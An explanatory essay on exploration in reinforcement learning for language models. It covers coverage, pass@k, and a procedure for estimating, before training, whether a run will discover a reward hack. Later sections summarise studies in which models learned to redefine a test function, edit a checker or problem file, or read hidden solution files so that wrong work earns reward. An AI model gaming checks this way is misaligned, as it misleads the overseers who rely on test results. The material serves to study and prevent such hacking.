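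Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviours with negligible starting probability if the reward also rose for near misses. The first of the four unusual choices would appear in about one response in 100. If each choice earned some reward by itself, training could make the first common before the model needed the second. With partial rewards, the formula should therefore use the probability of the least likely step that has to happen before any further reward arrives.

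### Truncated sampling and the penalty for leaving the starting model

The check should use the sampler's probabilities, which may differ from the model's own. Many samplers drop unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95% and one token has a probability of 99%, top-p sampling always picks that token. A response that needs any other token at that point has an expected count of zero however long the run, unless training on other responses makes the missing token likely enough to pass the cutoff.

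Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely sequences more likely to be sampled. Suppose a sequence requires the less likely token at each of four choices, where the two options have probabilities of 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, the less likely token's probability rises to about 9%, and the whole sequence's probability rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 14,000. A temperature this high would also make much of the model's other text incoherent.

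Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Clay and colleagues describe as a guard against reward hacking and loss of fluency. It lets the model maximise the average of r/c minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives a response y a probability proportional to

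π₀(y) e^(r(y)/c)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response's probability at this optimum is more than e^(1/c) times larger or smaller than it was at the start. If c is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A response that starts at 1 in 100 million can then reach at most about 1 in 4,500, even if it is the only one that earns any reward.

In a finite run, a strong penalty keeps p close to its starting value, so the table's counts become better estimates. The penalty does not help the model find a behaviour that was initially very unlikely. In an endless run that reached the optimum, every response with a positive starting probability would keep a fixed positive probability, so the model would try it infinitely often. This would satisfy GLIE's exploration condition, but the policy would never become greedy, which GLIE also requires. A constant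 epsilon has the same effect.

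## Measuring what a pretrained language model can explore

A language model in training cannot come close to visiting every state-action pair infinitely often. Each state is a prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The example run in the previous section drew 320,000 responses, and even a run a billion times as long would leave almost all of the possible responses untried.

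Epsilon-greedy exploration would not help. If the model replaced each token with a random one 1% of the time, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten random tokens, and only one answer in 23,000 would contain none. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) points out that such random changes produce incoherent text rather than new ways to solve a problem.

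Reinforcement learning works anyway because of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. A pretrained model gives nearly all its probability to coherent answers, but there are still far too many of these to try. If a model has two likely next tokens at one position in 20, it has 2^50, or about 10^15, likely answers of 1,000 tokens. Most differ only in wording, though, and many may reach the same result. In practice, the model's samples only have to include some answers that earn a high reward.

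### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a starting model gives to the responses that would earn high reward. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

Here π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best policy under the penalty for moving away from π₀. A large C means poor coverage. Suppose one response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the penalty constant is 0.1. If the starting model gives that response a probability of 1%, the best policy gives it 99.6%, so C is about 100. It also takes an average of 100 samples from the starting model to get the first success.

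Foster and colleagues count the responses that the algorithm samples separately from those it submits for a reward. Rewards can be scarcer than samples when they come from a human grader or a slow proof checker. A method that scores every response it samples can need on the order of C rewards. Earlier work showed that an exploration bonus can make the number of rewards independent of C, but nobody knows how to run that method efficiently.

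Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can only sample from the model still needs on the order of C samples in the worst case. A bonus can therefore reduce the feedback needed, but the model still has to produce a good response. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and a number of samples polynomial in C. It uses extra samples from the starting model to narrow the search before requesting rewards.

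These theorems concern a simple class of models that reweight the starting model's responses according to a weighted sum of fixed features. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that can restart from partial responses needs good coverage only of individual tokens. In the previous section's example of four unusual choices, that means about 100 samples for each choice instead of about 100 million for the whole response.

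### How pretraining produces coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study why predicting the next token leads to good coverage. They define a coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) is at least N

Here π_D is the distribution of the training text, π̂ is the model, and y is a response drawn from π_D. The profile is the fraction of such responses that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π_D, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

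Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the next token. Low cross-entropy over whole responses guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is weak. It requires about e^(D/ε) samples to come within ε of the best success rate, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training text and the model. If D is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is about 10^43 samples. D also tends to grow with the length of the response.

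Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage much sooner than this guarantee suggests, and without its dependence on length. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task. The final divergence grew in proportion to the length of the responses, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During training, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best for repeated sampling.

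Good coverage on average can hide a missing behaviour, as a variant of one of their examples shows. Suppose one text in 10,000 shows a certain behaviour and a model learns from 5,000 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them shows it. If none does, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the behaviour zero probability, so sampling will never produce it. Yet the coverage profile is only 0.0001 for every N, which is almost perfect.

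### Does training add abilities or only make them reliable?

Nobody can calculate the coverage profile of a real model, because the exact distribution of its training text is unknown. Researchers usually sample many answers to problems with known solutions instead, and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, pass@k has the same formula as the chance that a group of k responses contains a behaviour. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over its problems.

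Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If further training makes it solve six of the problems every time and the other four never, both scores become 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained on mathematics and programming with automatically checked rewards. The trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The range of problems that a model could solve at all often shrank as training went on, and the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Results were similar across six training algorithms. Yue and colleagues concluded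 that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

Verma (2026) takes the same position in "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the usual order of training stages causes the narrowing. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. The narrowing appeared only when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions.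 Fine-tuning raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. They suspect that a model that has already seen the solutions has less to discover.

This evidence does not fully answer Yue and colleagues, because it stops at k = 32 and a base model might still catch up with more attempts. The main results also leave out some runs from early checkpoints that never improved.

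Dilkes and colleagues tested k up to 256 on 120 competition problems, using models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The results differed by model size.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8.0% | 10.4% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 14.4% | 22.9% | 63.3% | 64.2% |

At k = 256, the smaller model lost three or four problems and the larger one gained about one. That gain may have little to do with reasoning. The larger base model exceeded the 4,096-token limit in 21.6% of its answers, compared with 1.2% after training, so it may have failed some problems because its answers were cut off.

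### Combining skills the model already has

Another reply to Yue and colleagues concerns combining skills that a model has learned only separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld all examples of f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the new ability carried over to other settings.

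Qu tested when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both. Three small models first learned the operations separately, and some versions also saw 100 examples of combined sequences. Qu then trained every version with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table gives results on 150 new problems.

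| Model | Combined examples | pass@64 before | pass@64 after | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 48.2% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 32.2% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

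All the models could carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without combined examples, the two Qwen models never produced a complete solution and learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, although it too had solved none of the 150 problems beforehand. It could learn because, according to the training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before training. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000.

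These results fit both sides of the dispute. Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, but only in models that could already produce a complete solution occasionally. The gain in pass@64 shows that training did more than make common solutions reliable. Qu argues that whether training creates abilities depends on what the base model can do at the start, so the question has no general answer.

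Testing skills one at a time can also mislead. Qu trained other versions on the first operation alone, then on 300 combined examples. These versions almost always failed at the second operation by itself but used it correctly in some combined problems, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%.

### Why pass@k is an imperfect measure

A score of zero does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Qu drew 9,600 answers per model, 64 for each of 150 problems. If none is correct, the average success rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,200 (at 95% confidence). At that success rate, a training run that draws 320,000 responses would contain about 100 correct ones. The test problems may also differ from the training problems, as they did for Gemma.

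A high score can also be misleading, because a model may guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. Qu's protocol, which follows Yue and colleagues on this point, therefore includes checking the reasoning in a random sample of correct answers.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature and the length limit, so a comparison between a base model and its trained version should use settings close to those in training. A large k can count solutions that training would rarely find. For example, a base model may produce one solution once in five attempts and another once in 100,000, but a training run that samples each problem a few hundred times will usually miss the second.

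### The experiment with a film quote

In the film-quote experiment from the previous section, Clay and colleagues directly controlled the starting probability of the *Forrest Gump* line that compares life to a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned some versions of the models on a mixture of 20% this quote and 80% other film quotes, which raised its probability to between 8% and 43%, depending on the model. They trained other versions to avoid the quote until it no longer appeared in 10,000 samples.

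When only the exact quote earned a reward, every version with the planted quote learned to produce it at least 92% of the time, while none of the versions trained to avoid it ever did. Clay and colleagues also trained unmodified models, once with this strict reward and once with partial credit based on how few single-character edits separated the text from the quote.

| Unmodified model | Before training | After the strict reward | After partial credit |
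|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The model that started at 0.48% did improve a little under the strict reward, although the paper counts it as a failure. Partial credit helped the two models with low starting rates much more, but it did not help the model that had never produced the quote. The paper's conclusion that a good enough reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" therefore goes beyond what this experiment shows, because every model that learned had a measurable starting rate.

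Clay and colleagues repeated the test on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The starting success rate was 3.9%, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B's for the quote. Yet the strict reward raised it to only 10.2%, so there is no single starting probability above which training succeeds. A larger language model then graded each answer for five intermediate steps, with more credit for the later ones, and success rose to 92.2%. Some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

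Partial credit can also leave a model stuck on a nearly correct answer. A version trained to avoid the correct answer never recovered it, but its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6. The reward function gives 0.6 for 118, the result of counting one pair twice, so the model may have converged on that answer.

In a separate experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards to see how the choice of prompts affects training. With 10,000 varied prompts, the outputs of the model OLMo 3 became more random and its scores collapsed across subjects. With 100 mathematics prompts, its outputs became slightly less random, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, but it mostly kept its other abilities. A Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved on a similarly narrow set of prompts. Random rewards reinforce whatever the model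 samples most, so their effect depends on what the model already tends to do on those prompts.

### Ways to widen exploration

The table lists the measured effects of several methods for helping a model find better answers. The percentages are success rates per attempt after reinforcement learning, without and with each method. They come from different tasks and small models, so they support only a rough comparison.

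| Change | Source | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for steps, one AIME problem | Clay and colleagues | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B | Qu | 0% | 45.2% |
| Varied instructions, 1.7 billion parameters | Dilkes and colleagues | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Varied instructions, 4 billion parameters | Dilkes and colleagues | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| Branching at uncertain tokens, base model | Choraria and colleagues | 27% | 16% |
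| Branching at uncertain tokens, post-trained model | Choraria and colleagues | 61% | 59% |

The largest gains came from changes that gave the model information about the solution, while changes that only altered how the model sampled had small or negative effects. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that drawing more responses per prompt did not change the final result. On harder mathematics problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

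Branching is a form of tree search. When an attempt fails, the method returns to tokens where the model was uncertain and tries other continuations. In the tests without training described earlier, Choraria and colleagues found that branching lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 90% to 64% for one base model but raised it from 85% to 91% for another. They did not tune the method for training, so the training results in the table may understate what it can do.

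Entropy control gives the model a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that training does not settle on one kind of answer too early. According to Yang and colleagues, uncertainty is concentrated in a small share of tokens, such as those where the model plans its next step, so several methods apply the bonus only to those tokens. Models have performed well both with and without such bonuses.

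A curriculum makes early success more likely by changing the tasks. Some curricula begin with easy problems, while others start the model near the end of a known solution and move the starting point back as the model improves. In the example of four unusual choices, starting just before the last one raises the chance of success to 1 in 100. Yang and colleagues found little evidence comparing curricula with the other approaches.

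Dilkes and colleagues tried to vary the model's overall strategy rather than its individual tokens. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. Five followed different general instructions, such as looking for a symmetry in the problem, and three had no instruction. The model also learned to reproduce the correct answers without seeing the instructions. The gain at 1.7 billion parameters held up across five training runs. The decline at 4 billion could have been due to chance.

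The base models showed the same pattern before any training. The instructions raised pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% in the smaller model but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% in the larger one. Dilkes and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a base model's pass@k with and without the instructions, which takes little compute, to test whether they are worth using in training. So far, the evidence for this test comes from these two models.

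## Estimating whether a training run will find a reward hack

Coverage matters for unwanted responses as well as wanted ones, so developers can sample the starting model before a run to estimate whether training will find a reward hack.

### The procedure

1. List the hacks the environment allows. In the workshop there is only the button, but a coding environment can allow dozens. The problem set in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* has 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes the expected answers.
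2. Sample the starting model on the training prompts, with the settings the run will use, and count each hack separately.
3. Multiply each hack's rate by the number of responses the run will draw. This gives the expected number of tries.
4. Correct for what the count leaves out, such as hacks nobody listed, rates that change during training, and how much better the hack pays than an honest attempt.

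A stricter test that the model cannot influence makes the counting easier. Any response that passes the training test but fails the stricter one is a possible hack, even if nobody listed it. Some of these responses will be ordinary mistakes that the training test was too weak to catch, as were many of the apparent hacks in one of EleutherAI's runs.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the hacks. They let finished models play text games with access to a mock file system that contains, for example, a hidden file with the solution, and a program flags any attempt to read it. Grok 4.1 Fast read the solution file in 56% of its trials but never tried to edit its opponent's instructions, so one hack's rate can be a poor guide to another's. Most models hacked more on harder games, so a sample of easy games can understate how often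 a model hacks. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones, they often needed several games before their first hack, so short samples can miss hacks that appear only in long interactions.

### A worked case

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the model can define that function itself. If it does, its version replaces the real one, and a wrong solution earns full reward when the model's version checks nothing.

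Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses were hacks or attempted hacks. Each training step draws 256 responses, 16 for each of 16 problems, and a run lasts 200 steps. If the rate stayed constant, the expected numbers would be:

- 0.23 tries per step, or one every four or five steps
- about 18 tries by step 80
- about 46 tries in the whole run of 51,200 responses

The chance that the model never tries the hack in the first 20 steps is about 1%, so the run is almost certain to sample it early. The model learned to hack in every run without countermeasures. Hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked on 79% of test problems.

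The count of 18 is too high if only successful hacks matter, because the 0.09% includes other attempts to replace the test function. Some of those responses may also solve the problem correctly, and so receive no more reward than an honest solution. They can still lead to hacking, because the reward reinforces the habit of writing a test function. Wong and colleagues found evidence of this when they excluded every actual hack from the updates. Attempts to replace the function still became more common, and the trained models hacked 0.9% of the time, compared with about 0% when hacks were penalized instead. Near-hacks are therefore worth counting too.

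### When no hack appears in the sample

Suppose the developers had drawn only 1,000 responses before training. At a hack rate of 0.09%, there is a 41% chance that none contained a hack. A sample with no hacks therefore gives only an upper bound on the rate.

If the true rate of hacks is p, the chance that n independent samples contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one hack in the sample would be more than 95%. The table applies this bound to the run of 51,200 responses.

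| Clean samples | Highest plausible rate | Highest plausible number of expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 154 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.15 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.05 |

Even if the developers draw 100,000 samples, about twice as many as the run draws, and find no hack, the model could still try the hack once or twice during the run. To limit the chance of any try to about 5%, they need roughly 60 times as many clean samples as the run has responses. The samples must also have the same mix of prompts as the run, because a thousand responses to ten prompts reveal little about a hack that works only on a different prompt.

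It takes less compute to make the hack more likely and then correct for the change. EleutherAI tested this in a follow-up study while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with words likely to lead to an exploit and measured how often one followed. They then scaled that rate down according to how unlikely the model was to write those words on its own.

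At the first checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Over a run of 51,200 responses, the expected number of exploit attempts is 0.00015 at the first rate and 15 at the second. The method failed because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning. At a slightly later checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. Trends in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but this was an easy test because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data.

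### Eight models in one environment

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same opportunity to hack. In each problem, the model has to combine some given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the checker, and it returns edited versions of both, so it can change the problem or replace the checker with one that always reports success. One model could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, the value of an expression it had already tried.

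Each run made five passes over 4,000 problems and sampled eight responses per problem on each pass, for a total of 160,000 responses. Of the eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the actual task.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. These were all the solutions that had passed the checker, and about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most likely token, and on 85% with ordinary random sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, the same model's hacking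 rate stayed near zero throughout.

Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the cheating solutions, though it might have if they had made up a larger share of the examples. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning, but about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on a set of 2,000 examples in which 5% to 20% were cheating solutions. Khalifa and colleagues did not test the 8B model with these larger shares.

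These results do not directly test the expected-tries calculation, because "almost never" covers too wide a range. Starting rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million would both look like zero on a chart, but in a run of this size the first would give 160 expected tries and the second 0.016. A developer would need far more precise measurements to tell the models apart.

Different models used different hacks, even though the environment was the same for all eight. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always changed the problem, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checker. A developer who looked only for changes to the checker would have found no hacking by the smaller model. Searching the fine-tuning data for cheating can also show which hacks the model has learned about before any appear in a sample.

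### Models that need help to find the hacks

EleutherAI wanted to study hacking as it emerged but had trouble producing it. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on their hackable coding problems. Each problem description included hints that made it possible to work out the exploit. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

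The model family alone does not explain this, since Qwen3-4B readily learned to hack in the LeetCode study. The variety of exploits is probably a factor. On LeetCode, one hack works on every problem, and the prompt names the function to replace. In EleutherAI's environment, each problem can be exploited with only one of the 26 kinds of hack. If the kinds are equally common, each gets about 4% of the responses. Learning one kind helps with the others only if the model generalises, and EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise in this way.

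A fine-tuning experiment supports that suspicion. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were tested on 13 other kinds. Both found about 35% of these new exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Prompting a model to look for hacks therefore measures how many it can find, which may be far more than it would try in training.

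Other researchers have deliberately given models the missing knowledge. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) studied how learning to hack affects a model's behaviour on unrelated tests. Some of the models read descriptions of the hacks in the prompt, while others learned about them beforehand from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers.

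*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom, suggests why such help is useful. It covered three hacks and four open models, two each from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In tests before reinforcement learning, the original models never hacked without a description of the hacks. After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, they did, but at an extremely low rate. A run that starts with no measurable hacking may never produce an example for training to reinforce.

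With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in the subsequent reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When Golechha and colleagues also described the hacks in the prompt, all four models learned to hack, even though the prompt told them not to use the hacks. In the runs that relied on documents alone, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration by drawing more responses per problem and loosening a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

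The effect of training on documents about reward hacking is hard to predict. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating any hacks, can raise or lower its hacking rate.

### Why the starting rate does not fix the timing

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test of how the starting rate affects timing. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 128 stories about an ancient forest at each step and received a hidden reward for including a particular word. The table adds the expected number of stories containing the word in the first step.

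| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Expected in the first step | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are slow to emerge rather than impossible, which fits the calculation as long as the run is long enough to sample them. The lowest starting rates are uncertain, though. All the starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story, in which case the true rate could be between about 0.004% and 0.9%.

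Timing also depends on how much reward the model can get without hacking. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model had to meet explicit writing requirements, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The word appeared in half the responses after 38 steps when the requirements were almost impossible to meet, 47 when the model already met them, and 77 when the model could still gradually improve. The result for the easy task depends on the hidden reward being added to the task reward. On LeetCode, where a hack gets no more reward than a correct solution, easy problems should not make the hack appear sooner.

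In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of hacking on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs that produced more than 19 million responses. They trained two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems. Most runs had the run_tests() loophole, and in the rest the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They define the onset of hacking as the first step in which at least half the responses are hacks.

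The starting rate of hacking did not determine when onset occurred. Some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach onset than models that began with little hacking. The same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training settings, and the timing also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

Drawing more responses per prompt led to an earlier onset, partly because each step included more tries. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt quadruples the number of responses, so the same number of tries takes a quarter as many steps. Counting tries doesn't explain the effect of prompt order as easily. If the rates stay constant, reordering the prompts doesn't change the expected total number of tries, yet presenting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that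 this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run. Correct solutions to hard problems are rarer, so hacks face less competition from them.

To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores three probabilities for each prompt: that a response is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it simulates responses and updates the probabilities, including those for other prompts, using patterns learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of the larger model to predict five others.

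One of the eight predictions was probably trivial. Both methods had zero error for the combination with a lower learning rate, most likely because none of its runs reached the onset. Deng and colleagues record the final step in such cases. Without that combination, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders likely to delay hacking. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment in which a detector has already recognised the hack, so it cannot forecast an unknown hack. It also needs precise starting rates. For the run_tests() loophole, they drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about 17 times as many as in an average run, though they could reuse the results for every combination of settings.

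A model might also avoid some actions during training, in which case estimates based on its earlier samples would be too high for the number of times it tries them.

### Warning signs at checkpoints that still look clean

Developers can repeat the sampling during training, but a low hacking rate at one checkpoint may not last. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for earlier warning signs in a 14-billion-parameter coding model they trained on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same hacked solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. The checkpoint's score was the share of solutions for which two other language models judged that all three answers showed strong understanding.

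Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores had a hacking rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores reached 37%. Checkpoints where the model already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25% over the same period, so the score was sometimes a better predictor of later hacking than current behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's internal activity that matched the three kinds of understanding. These signals appeared four to seven steps before the corresponding answers and long before frequent hacking. But the researchers derived the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer could not have built the same probes in time to warn about that run, though probes from one run might help with a later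 one. The scores based on questions do not have this limitation, but they require examples of the hacks.

The scores also indicated a risk of renewed hacking when the hacking rate was low. Partway through training, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. Hacking fell from 40% of responses to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests, the hacking rate reached 25% again after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A low starting rate is therefore less reassuring if the model has previously trained on tests it could hack.

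## Judging the argument that agents will not pursue reward they never tried

Counting how often a model samples a hack is most useful if an agent has to try an action before it will pursue the reward the action brings. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, relies partly on that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay argues that trained agents will not, in general, come to care about reward for its own sake. One part of it concerns the convergence theorems:

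1. The theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach a policy that is optimal for its reward.
2. If the conditions held for people, anyone would end up taking a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.
3. The conditions include trying every action.
4. No agent in the real world will do that, because trying everything even once would soon kill it.
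5. So its learning algorithm will not make it try tampering with its reward either.
6. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect tampering.

Step 4 is sound, as the robot that could cut its own power cable showed. Step 6 is also right about any agent that fails the conditions, but its conclusion is modest. When a theorem's conditions fail, we can't use it to predict whether the agent will tamper, so an agent that is not guaranteed to tamper may still do so.

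Step 5 is the weak step, because an agent can leave almost every action untried and still press the button, since pressing it is not deadly. The small Qwen model in the LeetCode experiment sampled only a tiny fraction of its possible responses, yet it was almost certain to attempt the hack within its first 20 training steps.

Turner considers an agent that hits its reward button by chance early in training, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do to the agent. Safety then depends on the builders' precautions as well as on how agents explore. But in many coding environments, the model can reach the checker from the first step.

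### Value iteration needs no tries

Step 3 describes Q-learning, but the drug example uses value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman optimality equation to a whole table of values, using known rewards and transitions. In the workshop, starting from zeros, the first round gives 5 for pressing and 1 for working. The second gives 4.5 for walking to the panel and 1.9 for working, so walking already looks better before anyone has pressed anything. Value iteration needs a correct model of the environment, but the agent need not have ever acted in it.

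In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. "Model-free" methods do not learn to predict the results of actions. The restriction excludes value iteration and Q-learning, so the drug example now illustrates methods the essay does not cover.

The argument needs restating for policy gradients, because infinite visitation can follow from the method rather than being assumed, as it can for the plain gradient in bandit problems. The restated argument is a practical one, that an agent can take longer to try an improbable action than any real training run lasts.

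### Agents that plan

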